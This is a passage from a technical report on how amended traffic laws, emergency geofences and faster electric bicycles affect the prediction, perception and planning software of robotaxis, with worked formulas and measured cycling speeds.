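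Laws that let cyclists roll through stop signs affect a robotaxi's prediction step, which has to estimate whether an approaching rider will stop. The stop sign and the robotaxi's own duty to stop at it stay the same. Priority is also unchanged, because Idaho's law requires the rider to yield to any vehicle that is in the junction or close enough to be an immediate hazard. Colorado defines a reasonable speed for rolling through as less than 10 mph, and most of the other laws use 15 mph. A rider 10 metres from the junction arrives in 2.2 seconds at 10 mph and in 1.5 seconds at 15 mph. Where the law requires a full stop, a law-abiding rider at that distance should already be braking. Under the newer laws, the same rider may coast to the line and yield only at the last moment, so a lack of braking is less useful for predicting what the rider will do next.

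That change matters less than it might, because most cyclists had not been stopping before. In the studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed, the share of cyclists who came to a complete stop at stop signs ranged from 2% to 57%. The top figure comes from Berkeley, California, where Ayres and colleagues (2015) watched 73 riders. When there was cross traffic, 57% stopped and the rest slowed down. With no cross traffic, only 3% stopped, 81% slowed and 16% went through at full speed. In Chicago, Caldwell and colleagues (2016) found that only 9% stopped when there was cross traffic, and 25% rode through without slowing. Both cities are in states that still required a full stop.

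A prediction model that assumed cyclists would stop was therefore wrong before any of these laws, and a model trained on real riders had probably already learned most of the new behaviour. Cyclists' behaviour differs more between Berkeley and Chicago than a statute seems likely to change it, so counts from the city where the vehicle drives are more useful than the text of the state's law.

Studies that compare the same places before and after such a law are rare, and they count crashes rather than stops. Jackson and colleagues compared four urban areas in states with new laws to four in neighbouring states, over the 24 months before and after each law. For each type of junction, they modelled the running total of bicycle crashes, adjusted for estimated bicycle and car traffic, and tested whether it grew more slowly once the law applied. In all 14 comparisons with enough data, they estimated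 that the law lowered the monthly crash rate relative to the control area. The estimated reductions ranged from 0.8% to 7.9%, and 12 of them were statistically significant.

These results are weaker than they look, partly because some rest on a handful of crashes. At suburban stop signs around Dover, Delaware, crashes fell from five to two, while in the control area of Lancaster, Pennsylvania, they fell from 23 to 15. Each monthly point is also a running total that includes every earlier crash, so the points are not independent, and a standard significance test will tend to overstate the certainty of the result. Some of the largest falls, of 5.5% and 6.3%, occurred at urban traffic lights in Oregon and Washington, although the new laws there did not change the rules for traffic lights. Jackson and colleagues suggest that riders may have wrongly believed the new freedom applied at lights too,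 but some other difference between the areas seems at least as likely a cause.

The published figures for Spokane, Washington, and its control area, Coeur d'Alene in Idaho, also conflict. The crash counts for Spokane add up to 28 before the law and 8 after it. The breakdown of cyclists by sex gives those same totals for Coeur d'Alene, and another table lists police findings on 162 cyclists in Spokane. It looks as if someone swapped the two names in the crash counts. If the statistical model used the swapped names, the fall in crashes attributed to Washington's law took place in Idaho, where the law did not change during the study.

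There is even less evidence on behaviour. Jackson and colleagues compared what police had written about riders involved in crashes before and after the laws, such as ignoring a traffic signal or failing to yield, and found no notable change. In Dover, for example, police recorded four riders who ignored a sign or signal in the two years before the law and two in the two years after. This offers some reassurance that the laws don't make cyclists reckless, but it cannot show how often ordinary riders roll through intersections, which is the information needed to build a prediction model.

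New York City Council's *A Local Law to amend the administrative code* (2024) lets pedestrians cross any roadway at any point, except on limited-access highways, and cross against the signal. Pedestrians who do so do not have the right of way and must yield to traffic that does, but failing to yield does not violate the section, so the section sets no penalty for it. The council passed the bill on 26 September 2024. It became law a month later without the mayor's signature and took effect 120 days after that, in February 2025.

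Jaywalking had been illegal in New York City since 1958, but nearly every New Yorker did it, according to CBS News' *Jaywalking officially legalized in New York City*. If the new law affects robotaxis at all, it will be through a prior shift, with people stepping out between junctions more often. The increase is probably small, because the law removed a penalty for something that was already common. Developers should not have expected the old ban to keep people on the kerb, and the new law is not a reason to brake for everyone who stands there. Counts of mid-block crossings on the same streets before and after February 2025 would show whether any adjustment is necessary.

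### A beacon in place of the warning triangle

Spanish drivers used to mark a broken-down car with warning triangles on the road. Since 1 July 2021 they have been able to use the V-16, a flashing beacon placed on the highest part of the car, according to *Instrucción MOV 2025/1* (2025) from Spain's traffic authority, DGT. The beacon became compulsory on 1 January 2026 and must be a connected model, according to a notice DGT (2025) published a few weeks earlier. Drivers can no longer use triangles instead. A connected beacon sends the car's position to a government platform (DGT, *V-16. Dispositivo de preseñalización de peligro*).

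For the perception software, this is a covariate shift. The correct output is still "stopped vehicle ahead", but the image has changed from a car with a red triangle behind it to a car with an orange light on its roof. A model trained on recordings from before July 2021 may have had no examples of the beacon. It may also confuse the light with those on recovery trucks or road-maintenance vehicles, which often move slowly instead of standing still. Because the light flashes, it may be dark in a single image, so the software has to compare several consecutive images.

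The warning has also moved. If a triangle stood 50 metres behind the car, a robotaxi approaching at 90 km/h gained 2 seconds of warning, provided it could recognise the triangle and the car from the same distance. The beacon is on the car's roof, so it doesn't add those 2 seconds. It may be visible from further away than a triangle on the ground, which could make up for the loss, but a developer would have to test that with the vehicle's own cameras.

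The change should make the robotaxi's task easier in two ways. Drivers no longer have to walk along the road to set out triangles, so there should be fewer people on foot near stopped cars. DGT also sends the beacon's position to navigation apps and on-board computers, and a robotaxi that receives it can slow down before its cameras detect anything. The robotaxi should not rely on this message, however, because a car may stop where there is no mobile signal, or its driver may not own a beacon. The newspaper El Cronista reported that fines for drivers without one would not begin immediately, so triangles may still appear on Spanish roads for some time, and the software has to recognise both devices.

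### Why behaviour does not follow the date

A legal duty can change overnight because it depends only on which law is in force. People's behavior on the road depends on whether they have heard of the change, their habits, the risk of a fine and the road layout, and few of these change on the day the law does.

Many people never hear of a new rule. Hurwitz and colleagues (2023), whose survey Jackson and colleagues summarise, asked residents of three states about the stop-sign laws. In Washington, where the law dated from 2020, 5% of people who did not cycle knew of it. In Idaho, where the law was about 40 years old, 22.5% of non-cyclists and 43% of cyclists knew of it. A cyclist who knows the rule may therefore roll towards a driver who expects a full stop. A robotaxi's prediction software can avoid that mistake, but a human driver in the next lane may brake or swerve in surprise, and the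 robotaxi has to allow for that too.

Even a well-known rule may have little effect on what drivers do. More than two years after Germany's amendment, drivers kept the legal minimum distance in only 30% of measured overtaking manoeuvres, according to the Universität Freiburg's *Neue Studie zu Erwartungen und Realität von sicheren Überholvorgängen im Radverkehr* (2022). Cyclists felt safe in marked cycle lanes, but drivers often passed them more closely there than on roads without such lanes. *Überholabstände Kfz-Rad* (2025), a conference paper on experiments with passing distances, also reports that drivers often fail to keep the minimum. In Bremen, the cyclists' association ADFC measured 43 passes on designated cycle streets, 39 of them in one street, and found that 86% were closer than 1.5 metres. The sample is small, and the association campaigns for cyclists.

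None of these figures has a matching measurement from before April 2020, so they cannot show whether the amendment made drivers leave more room. They do show that a robotaxi in a German town should be built to handle other drivers passing cyclists too closely. They are also a reason not to train it to pass cyclists by copying human drivers, because at the rate measured in Freiburg, 70% of the recorded passes would be illegal.

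The value that governs the vehicle's own conduct should change on the date set in the statute. The separate value for how other people behave should change only when measurements show that their behaviour has changed. Until measurements exist, the developer has to assume either the old behaviour or the new, and which assumption is safer depends on the type of law.

When a law restricts other road users, as in Japan, overlooking their old behaviour is usually more dangerous than overlooking the new, so the robotaxi should still expect cars at the speeds drivers used before. If a law instead gives people more freedom, as in Delaware or New York, the robotaxi could be unprepared for the new behaviour, and the developer should allow for it from the day the law takes effect, or earlier if people were already doing it. Under Germany's passing rule, the robotaxi must be ready for both old and new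 behaviour. In the street described above, an oncoming driver who obeys the rule will enter the robotaxi's lane by 1.45 metres to get round a cyclist, while one who ignores it may enter by less but leave the cyclist no room to swerve.

Obeying a new rule among drivers who ignore it carries some risk. A robotaxi that keeps to 30 km/h on an unmarked Japanese road may be followed closely by a driver used to going faster. If it waits behind a cyclist in Germany for 90 seconds, the driver behind may try to overtake both at once. The robotaxi cannot break the law to avoid this, but it can brake more gently when someone is close behind, or pull over where there is room to let the other driver pass. A developer who tests the vehicle only among simulated drivers who obey the new rule will not find out whether it does either of these well.

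## Getting a change of law into the vehicle on time

A new traffic duty applies to automated vehicles from the date set in the statute, so the developer needs to have the change ready by then. Japan's government promulgated its default speed limit of 30 km/h just over 25 months before it took effect, and New York allowed 120 days for its law on crossing the street. Emergency orders leave far less time. Since July 2026, local officials in California have been able to close an area to automated vehicles, and the manufacturer then has two minutes to pass the order to its fleet.

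The steps are much the same whatever the notice period. Someone must spot the change, read it, decide which component it affects, encode it, test the result and switch it on where and when the new law applies.

### Finding the change and choosing the component

One service area can fall under many authorities. Waymo, a robotaxi company, carries passengers around the San Francisco Bay Area and in dozens of cities in Los Angeles County, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. The state sets the general rules of the road, but a city can close a street or ban a turn. Suppose a service covers 40 cities and each changes 25 local orders a year. A team that finds 99% of those 1,000 changes still misses 10. The vehicle may obey some of the missed orders by reading the signs, so the most serious misses are orders that have no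 signs, or whose signs the road crew has not yet put up.

Digital traffic orders should reduce these misses. A digital traffic order is a local authority's legal order, such as one closing a street between two dates, written as structured data with coordinates and times. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers require traffic authorities to supply information about their orders. Software can compare these records with the vehicle's map every night, which is impractical with notices in local newspapers. The records can still be wrong if a clerk enters the wrong end date or road works overrun, so the vehicle has to keep reading signs. Where the record and the sign give different speed limits, the vehicle can obey the lower one until someone checks which is correct.

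Whoever reads the amendment on Germany's passing rule should record at least whom the rule binds (drivers of motor vehicles), whom it protects, the two distances, where each applies, any exceptions and the start date. An engineer who noted only "1.5 metres" would program the wrong distance for country roads.

Which component to change depends on what the vehicle would get wrong without an update. If it would rely on an outdated fact about a place, the change belongs in the map. If it would fail to recognise a new sign or device, the perception software needs new training examples. If it would detect everything correctly but still choose the wrong manoeuvre, the change belongs in the driving policy, the part of the planner that chooses between manoeuvres. Germany's rule mainly affects the driving policy, but the map must also show where each town begins.

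A change in traffic law can affect a component that the order's title may not suggest. The *Final Statement of Reasons*, in which the California Department of Motor Vehicles explains its 2026 rules for automated vehicles, says that driverless heavy trucks may use a local road with a posted limit of 25 mph or less only if it lies on a direct route between places such as depots, distribution centres and charging stations. If a city lowers a street's limit from 30 to 25 mph, a robotaxi needs only an updated speed limit in its map, but the street may be closed to driverless heavy trucks. A developer who filed the order under speed limits would keep sending trucks down it.

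### Writing the rule as a formula

Engineers need a statement of the rule that is separate from the planner's own code, so that they can check the planner against it. Researchers have used temporal logic for this, a notation for what must be true at each moment over a period. For a given cyclist c, the German minimum in towns becomes

G( (town ∧ overtaking(c)) → d(c) ≥ 1.5 )

G stands for "globally" and means that the statement in brackets must be true at every moment of the drive. "Town" is true while the vehicle is inside a town, and "overtaking(c)" while it is overtaking that cyclist. The symbol ∧ means "and". The arrow means that if the left side is true, the right side must be too, so the formula sets no minimum distance when the vehicle is not overtaking. The right side, d(c) ≥ 1.5, means that the sideways distance between the vehicle and the cyclist is at least 1.5 metres.

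To check a recorded drive, a program evaluates the part in brackets at each time step. Suppose a car 4.8 metres long passes a bicycle 1.8 metres long while travelling 30 km/h faster. The two are at least partly side by side for about 0.8 seconds. Suppose "overtaking" is true only during that time. The recording, whose values are invented, has five samples per second from a town street.

| Time (s) | Overtaking | Distance (m) | Part in brackets |
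|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | No | 1.38 | True |
| 0.2 | Yes | 1.56 | True |
| 0.4 | Yes | 1.52 | True |
| 0.6 | Yes | 1.46 | False |
| 0.8 | Yes | 1.53 | True |
| 1.0 | No | 1.20 | True |

One false row makes the whole formula false, so the car broke the rule. The program can also report how far the car was from complying. The smallest value of d − 1.5 while the car was overtaking is −0.04 metres, a shortfall of 4 centimetres. If the sensors can be wrong by 10 centimetres, that result doesn't settle whether the car broke the law, and a planner has to aim for at least 1.6 metres to be sure of complying.

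The verdict also depends on the definition of "overtaking", which the engineers had to supply. If overtaking began when the car pulled out and ended when it had moved back in, the rows at 0.0 and 1.0 seconds would fail too, as would nearly every overtaking manoeuvre, because a car that starts directly behind a cyclist has no sideways distance from the cyclist. The narrower definition is more sensible, but it is an interpretation of the law, so it belongs in the list of recorded assumptions with its source.

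A car that never overtakes anyone satisfies the formula, so a test report must include the number of overtaking manoeuvres. The program also finds no violation if the perception software missed a cyclist, so people or better sensors must mark the road users independently.

Engineers can use the formula before the amendment takes effect by running it on last year's drives. If 3,000 of 8,000 overtaking manoeuvres came within 1.5 metres of the cyclist, they know roughly how often the new rule will change the vehicle's decision. The recordings cannot show how the cyclist and the traffic behind would have moved if the car had waited instead of passing, so testing that requires a simulation or a track. The test cases should also lie close to every limit in the rule, with gaps of 1.49 and 1.51 metres, streets just inside and just outside a town, and the minutes before and after midnight on the start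 date.

### Duties without a number

Many traffic laws require drivers to take "due care" or something like it, which doesn't translate directly into a formula. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets out how the EU approves fully automated vehicles, contains both duties of this kind and duties with numerical limits. Where no specific traffic rule applies, a vehicle carrying standing or unbelted passengers must keep its combined horizontal acceleration to 2.4 m/s² or less, which an engineer can easily write as a formula. The same annex requires the system to keep "appropriate distances" from other road users but gives no figure.

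For the second kind, a developer has to choose a measurable substitute and state its source. Court rulings can supply one. For the German duty to leave "sufficient" room, for example, courts had settled on 1.5 metres years before the traffic code did. A team that monitors only legislatures will miss such rulings, so court decisions need monitoring too.

A substitute can also be too weak for a particular case. Passing a child who is wobbling on a bicycle at exactly 1.5 metres satisfies the formula but might still be careless. A developer can use the formula to prove that a vehicle broke the minimum, but to prove that it took due care, the developer has to compare it with careful human drivers in the same situations. The EU text suggests a similar comparison by requiring manufacturers to take account of data on "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles" when they decide how much risk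 is acceptable.

### Language models as readers and translators

Developers have dozens of authorities to watch, so they have a reason to automate the reading. Large language models, which learn to generate text by training on very large collections of it, could retrieve the provisions that apply to a given place and situation. They could also translate a provision into a formula like the one above.

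A good test of translation needs a set of provisions for which lawyers and engineers have agreed on a correct formula. The test should run the model's formula and the agreed one on the same recorded and invented drives and count the drives on which they disagree. Comparing the formulas symbol by symbol would be misleading, because two formulas can look different and mean the same thing. The drives have to include rare cases, because if the model drops the exception for a certain kind of junction, the formulas will disagree only on drives that include such a junction.

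Some mistakes are easy to overlook because the result still looks reasonable. If a model joins "town", "overtaking" and "d ≥ 1.5" with "and" instead of an implication arrow, the formula contains the right terms but requires the car to be overtaking a cyclist at every moment. A test drive exposes this error at once. A formula that requires 1.5 metres both in towns and on country roads is harder to catch because it passes every test in a town.

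For retrieval, missing a relevant provision is worse than including an irrelevant one, which a person can discard. Suppose 20 provisions apply to a junction and the model finds each with a probability of 98%, independently of the others. It then finds all 20 only 67% of the time (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), so it misses at least one at about a third of such junctions.

A language model may also repeat the old version of a law that it learned in training. This is easier to detect if the model is given the amended text and asked to name the clause behind each part of the formula. If this work is done in an office months before the law takes effect, the model can run for hours and a person can check the result. Ullrich and colleagues expect some newer driving architectures to make it easier to build language models into the driving software. For traffic law this looks like a poor choice at present, because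 the vehicle would then act on a mistranslation that nobody had read.

### Editing a line or retraining a network

In a planner with explicit rules, the minimum gap may be a single line of code such as `min_gap_town = 1.0`. An engineer can edit that line and see exactly what changed. An end-to-end planner, a single network that has learned from recorded driving to turn sensor data into a path, has no such line because the old gap, like Japan's old speed limit, is spread through the recordings and the network's parameters.

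Ullrich and colleagues describe the trade-off in similar terms. Hand-written architectures are traceable, but they handle unforeseen situations less well, and adapting them takes manual effort. End-to-end networks can perform and generalise better, but they are harder to explain and need extensive retraining to adapt.

Retraining for the German rule would be awkward. A developer could delete every recorded pass closer than 1.5 metres, but where drivers pass as closely as they do in Freiburg, that would remove most of the passes. Those left would probably come mostly from wide or empty streets, where leaving room is easy. The network would then have few examples of waiting behind a cyclist on a narrow street, which is the decision the rule changes most. Retraining can also alter behaviour unrelated to cyclists, so the developer has to repeat many other tests.

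Editing one line can cause problems elsewhere, however, because other parts of the planner may rely on the old value. If engineers tuned the car's behavior for short waits, a new gap requirement that makes it wait 90 seconds could lead it to attempt a pass at a bad moment. Explicit rules also conflict, for instance when a parked van leaves no way forward except across a solid line, and somebody has to specify which rule yields. Supporters of learned planners can fairly argue that human drivers routinely resolve such conflicts and that recordings contain their solutions, while a rule book covering them all would be hard to maintain.

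Ullrich and colleagues propose a way to adapt a learned planner without retraining it from scratch. Developers first train a general driving model, then fine-tune it with a reward model for each country, which scores driving according to local law and custom. A second stage adapts the result to a particular vehicle. If the law set a new passing distance, the reward model would score close passes differently, and further training would move the planner towards the new behaviour. They also suggest modules that developers can exchange, such as a pedestrian predictor trained for one country.

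Ullrich and colleagues present a concept with open questions, and they haven't yet shown how reliably a new score changes behaviour. They also treat national borders as the natural boundary between environments. That works for Japan's default limit, but a reward model for the whole United States would be too coarse, because stop-sign laws differ between states and New York City has its own rule on crossing the street.

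A mixed design seems better for laws that contain a number. A learned planner proposes several paths, and a separate checker rejects any that break an explicit rule. When the law changes, an engineer can edit the checker. If a new law requires more space when passing a cyclist and the planner still proposes only close passes, the checker will reject them all and the car will stay behind the cyclist even when the road is clear. The planner therefore needs retraining eventually, but the checker keeps the vehicle legal until then. The checker helps much less with a requirement like due care, which may have no formula to check.

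### Switching the rule on

A developer can install the new rule weeks ahead and give it a start time, the area where it applies and, if the rule is temporary, an end time. In the formula, the start time becomes one more condition to the left of the arrow. Each vehicle then switches to the new rule by itself, so nobody has to update the whole fleet the moment the law changes.

A developer who is unsure exactly when a law takes effect can adopt stricter rules early and looser ones late. If a law tightens a duty, as in Germany or Japan, a vehicle that adopts it a day early drives more cautiously than it must, while one that adopts it a day late breaks the law. The reverse is true when a law gives the vehicle more freedom, for instance by raising a speed limit. Some changes are unsafe to adopt either early or late. When a city reverses a one-way street, a vehicle that switches too early or too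 late will meet oncoming traffic, so it is best to avoid that street until someone has confirmed the change.

A new rule also takes effect late in vehicles that never received the update. Suppose 2% of a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis were in a workshop or out of contact when the developer sent the new rule. Those 20 vehicles still have the old rule, and if each overtakes 50 cyclists a day, together they will overtake 1,000 cyclists a day under it. A vehicle can prevent this by checking the version of its rules before each trip and not starting if it lacks the current one.

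A vehicle can apply the wrong place's rule partway through a manoeuvre. Suppose a robotaxi needs 50 metres of road to overtake a cyclist, as in the earlier example. If it begins 30 metres before the end of a German town, it must leave 1.5 metres of clearance for the first 30 metres and 2 metres for the last 20. The planner has to look up the rule for the whole path in advance. If it checks only the vehicle's current position, the vehicle will be too close to the cyclist as it leaves the town.

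### What the law requires of manufacturers

The EU regulation makes the manufacturer responsible for keeping up with traffic law. The 2022 text requires an ADS to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates, and requires the manufacturer to have processes for the system's "continued compliance" over its lifetime. The European Commission gives worn sensors and new traffic scenarios as examples of what these processes should cover. It doesn't mention amended laws, but the two requirements together almost certainly cover them. The system must also support software updates, which have their own approval process.

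The data that the regulation requires would only partly help an investigator trace a rule that reached the vehicle late. The vehicle must store the date, time, position and software version with every event it records, so an investigator could tell which rules it was using. But it has to record crossing a lane line only when this happens in the 30 seconds before something more serious, such as a collision or an emergency manoeuvre. A robotaxi that passes a cyclist at a distance of 1.2 metres and continues without incident does not have to record it, so a manufacturer that wants to check its compliance has to store more data than the regulation requires.

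The European Commission amended these rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). The amendment adds provisions for automated valet parking and removes earlier limits on how many vehicles manufacturers can have approved for it, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026).

The UN's vehicle forum voted for a United Nations regulation on automated driving in June 2026, but the regulation is not yet in force. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month. In a formal notice dated 30 July, however, the United Nations (2026) still described it as a draft, with its number, 185, in square brackets. It will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, by the end of January 2027. Manufacturers would have to show compliance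 with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. This evidence would cover the law as it stood on the day of the test, so a manufacturer would need new evidence after an amendment.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires that a vehicle be able to drive legally and safely to be authorised as self-driving. The Act makes a named company responsible for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the requirements for authorisation.

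China may place a similar responsibility on manufacturers. On 25 August 2026, its legislature began the first reading of an amended Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on automated vehicles, according to Global Times' *Chinese lawmakers review amendments to Road Traffic Safety Law* (2026). Under the draft, the producer or importer would be responsible for handling the case if a vehicle breaks a traffic rule while its self-driving function is active. The draft could still change before it becomes law.

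California already has a procedure for individual violations. Police there used to be unable to cite a car without a driver, because a ticket had to go to a licensed person. In San Bruno, officers watched a Waymo make an illegal U-turn at a traffic light and could not issue a ticket. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a violation can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must respond within 72 hours of receiving it, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV then reviews the incident and decides what the manufacturer must correct. If the manufacturer can't correct the fault, or the violations continue, the department can restrict or suspend its permit, as the Los Angeles Times reported. It can also limit a fleet's size, location or speed, or the weather in which it drives, according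 to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

A notice can be the first sign that a developer missed a local order. Within 72 hours, engineers should be able to find out whether the rule was absent from the vehicle, present but inactive, or active but not applied because the perception software made a mistake. This is much easier if they can look up the rule in a table than if they must infer it from a network's behaviour. The number of notices is a poor measure of how often vehicles break the law because it includes only violations that an officer saw.

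### Orders that take effect within minutes

California's emergency geofences, which are boundaries defined by coordinates, are the fastest rule change these vehicles have to handle. Under the state's 2024 statute AB 1777 and the 2026 regulations, a local emergency official can send manufacturers a message that closes an area, such as the area around a fire. Automated vehicles may not enter the closed area, and any already inside must leave. These emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

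The manufacturer must direct its fleet to leave within two minutes of receiving the message. The deadline seems to apply to the manufacturer's instruction, not to the vehicles' actual departure. The California DMV says it reworded its definition of the closed area to match the statute, under which a manufacturer "must issue direction to its fleet", after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law. In temporal logic, with time in seconds, the duty is

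G( message → F[0,120] instruction )

F stands for "finally" and means that the instruction must go out at some moment in the interval, here within 120 seconds of the message. A manufacturer can check this against its server logs. Checking that the vehicles stay out for as long as the official has specified requires a separate formula and position data from the vehicles. The official can extend the closure, so the software must be able to change the end time while the order is in force.

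Nobody can read, encode and test a new rule in two minutes, so the developer has to beforehand build and test a general function that accepts any boundary and duration. The message then only has to supply the values. The same approach would work for other short-notice orders, such as a street closure after a burst water main. The channel must also be secure, because anyone who could forge a message could clear a district of robotaxis.

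Even an instruction that meets the deadline can arrive too late for some vehicles. At 40 km/h, a robotaxi covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so before the message arrives it may enter an area that was over a kilometre away when the official sent it. Other vehicles may have no mobile signal or be stuck behind a fire engine with no legal way out. For these cases, the regulations also require manufacturers to answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds and to give the crews a way to override the vehicle's controls.

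California has since passed a law, SB 1246, that will let local authorities penalise a company whose vehicle blocks emergency crews for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). It applies from 2028, with fines of up to $10,000, according to IBTimes UK's *California Robotaxi Law 2028* (2026). A company can use the 30 minutes to send someone to move a stranded vehicle, but only if it has staff close enough to reach the vehicle through the traffic around an emergency.

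## Faster and more agile bicycles

Cyclists can become faster without any change in traffic law, and no authority announces when the change will begin. Electric motors are the main cause. In Switzerland, electric models rose from 3.9% of bicycles sold in 2008 to 32.2% in 2018, according to *Comparison of Injury Patterns between Electric Bicycle, Bicycle and Motorcycle Accidents*. In the Netherlands, 44% of recreational cyclists typically ride an electric bicycle and 39% an ordinary one, according to Fietsplatform's *Recreational cycling The Netherlands* (2025). Washington, DC's bike-share system began a trial of electric bicycles in 2018, and *Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) uses 89,259 electric trips from the system's 2023 GPS records. These figures cover sales, habits and rentals, so a developer still has to count the share of electric bicycles on a particular street.

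### Legal classes and the machines outside them

An ordinary European electric bicycle, or pedelec, has a motor of at most 250 watts that stops assisting above 25 km/h (*E-Bicycle as a Green and Physically Active Mode of Transport*). Speed pedelecs have motors that assist up to 45 km/h, and they belong to the same EU vehicle class as mopeds, L1e-B. *Analysis of initial speed pedelec usage for commuting purposes in Flanders* (Herteleer, Van den Steen and colleagues, 2022) reports that Belgium had 1,600 registered speed pedelecs in 2016 and 46,800 at the end of 2020, nearly all of them in Flanders.

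Many US states divide electric bicycles into three classes. Motor assistance ends at 20 mph (32 km/h) in classes 1 and 2, and at 28 mph (45 km/h) in class 3. China's national standard for electric bicycles, GB 17761, sets a top speed of 25 km/h. However, the Chinese term has also covered scooters with only rudimentary pedals, so Chinese and European figures for "e-bikes" may describe quite different machines.

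These European and American limits apply to the motor's assistance, and a strong rider can pedal faster. The law also affects where a robotaxi meets the fastest machines. Germany bars speed pedelecs from cycle paths. Belgium requires them to use the cycle path beside roads with a limit of 70 km/h or more, and lets riders choose between path and road where the limit is 50 km/h or less. In the Netherlands, speed pedelecs may travel at up to 30 km/h on a shared bicycle and moped track in town, 40 km/h on one outside town and 45 km/h on the carriageway, according to SWOV's *How fast do pedelec and speed pedelec riders cycle*. The Dutch government also plans to let municipalities test speed limits on cycle paths and study moving electric cargo bicycles used for goods transport to the road, according to NL Times' *Cabinet allows municipalities to experiment with speed limits for bicycles*. If these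 bicycles moved to the road, a robotaxi would have to follow or overtake them, where before it met them only at crossings.

Some owners modify a pedelec so that the motor keeps assisting above 25 km/h. SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, says this is easy and seems to happen regularly, but that there are no hard figures. It cites an estimate that one in three German pedelecs has a modified motor.

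The Dutch debate centres on fatbikes, which are electric bicycles with thick tyres. The transport minister's *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid* (Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat, April 2026) proposes a separate vehicle class for them but acknowledges that neither tyre width nor weight separates them cleanly from other electric bicycles. Changing the law normally takes two to two and a half years. A perception system would have the same difficulty distinguishing fatbikes, and it cannot see whether someone has altered the motor. The legal class is therefore a poor basis for assuming a top speed, and the developer needs measured speeds.

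### Measured speeds

*The German Naturalistic Cycling Study* (Schleinitz, Petzoldt and colleagues, 2017) provides the most detailed comparison. The researchers fitted wheel sensors and cameras to the volunteers' own bicycles in Chemnitz, Germany, and asked them to ride as usual. They analysed data from 85 people, of whom 28 rode ordinary bicycles, 48 pedelecs and nine speed pedelecs. Each took part for four weeks between July and November 2012, and together they rode nearly 17,000 km.

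Newer studies used other methods. NDC Nederland's *Snelheidsmetingen van ongehinderd rijdende fietspadgebruikers* (2023) used hand-held radar to measure the speeds of about 5,300 users of Dutch cycle paths at 15 sites. It included only people riding freely in dry weather, which raises the averages. ViaStrada (2024) reports roadside speeds from a 2020 survey in New Zealand. Herteleer and colleagues lent speed pedelecs to employees of ten companies for up to three weeks, and 98 of the employees supplied usable GPS records from their phones.

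| Study | Ordinary bicycle, mean (km/h) | Electric bicycle, mean (km/h) | Speed pedelec, mean (km/h) | Higher speeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schleinitz and colleagues, Germany | 15.3 | 17.4 | 24.5 | Above 30 km/h for 3.6%, 8.6% and 34% of distance, in the order of the columns |
| NDC Nederland, 2023 | 20.5 | 24.2 | 32.5 (24 riders) | Above 25 km/h: 5% of ordinary and 31% of electric bicycles |
| ViaStrada, flat sites | 24.5 | 29.7 | – | 85th percentile: 30 ordinary, 35 electric |
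| ViaStrada, hilly sites | 10.4 | 19.2 | – | 85th percentile: 13 ordinary, 25 electric |
| Herteleer and colleagues, Flanders | – | – | 31.1 | Mean 95th percentile on commutes: 40.1 |

Electric bicycles were faster than ordinary ones in every study that compared the two, but speeds varied more between places than between types of bicycle. Ordinary bicycles on flat ground in New Zealand were slightly faster on average than electric ones in the Netherlands. Part of that gap comes from how speed was measured, because a trip average includes slow stretches that a radar reading on an open path leaves out. A developer who copied a top speed from one country to another could still be badly wrong. The imaginary robotaxi service described earlier assumed that at most 1 rider in 1,000 exceeds 35 km/h. At the flat sites in New Zealand, 15% of riders had electric bicycles and about 15% of those rode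 faster than 35 km/h, which is roughly 2% of all riders, or about 20 times the assumed share.

Electric bicycles are faster than ordinary ones, especially on hills. *Physical activity when riding an electric assisted bicycle* compared the two over the same routes and found median speeds of 24.6 km/h by electric bicycle and 20.7 km/h by ordinary bicycle on the flat route, and 22.7 and 16.3 km/h on the hilly one. A robotaxi developer who measures riders only on flat streets will therefore underestimate how much motors have increased bicycle speeds on hills.

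The speed of bicycle traffic also depends on who rides. In Germany, pedelec riders aged 65 or over averaged 14.8 km/h, while people aged 40 or under on ordinary bicycles averaged 16.6 km/h. Schleinitz and colleagues thought it possible that electric bicycles had not yet raised average cycling speeds because their typical buyers were older. This is less reassuring in the Netherlands, where NDC Nederland's 2023 radar survey found that 46% of electric-bicycle riders aged 18 to 25 exceeded 25 km/h, compared with 14% of those over 50. If young people replace older riders, traffic gets faster even when the electric share stays constant, and a count of electric bicycles would not show the change.

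The same survey suggests that fatbikes are getting faster. They averaged 25.3 km/h across 100 measurements in 2022 and 28.4 km/h across 125 in 2023. Random variation would rarely produce such a difference, but the teams did not choose riders at random, and in Amsterdam they deliberately looked for unusual bicycles. The city's cyclists' union, which was then campaigning for a 20 km/h limit, recorded an average of 30 km/h for modified electric bicycles and up to 37 km/h for some fatbikes, according to NL Times' *Appeal for speed limit on Amsterdam bike paths* (2022).

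Some cyclists already rode fast without electric assistance. Racing cyclists averaged 27.1 km/h in the Dutch survey, compared with 23.6 km/h for standard electric bicycles. But a racing cyclist usually has a low posture and dropped handlebars, and a prediction model that receives images may have learned to associate these with speed. Someone on an electric bicycle can ride at the same speed while sitting upright with a shopping basket. The mismatch between appearance and speed is milder for electric cargo bicycles, which averaged 23.4 km/h in the 2022 survey despite their size.

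### A turn across a cycle path

As in the earlier example, a robotaxi leaving a side street must see at least v · T metres along the cycle path before it turns, where v is a rider's speed and T is the number of seconds the turn takes. If a building limits the view to D metres, a rider who comes into view is D / v seconds away. The table uses T = 4 seconds and D = 20 metres. Its last column assumes the rider takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s².

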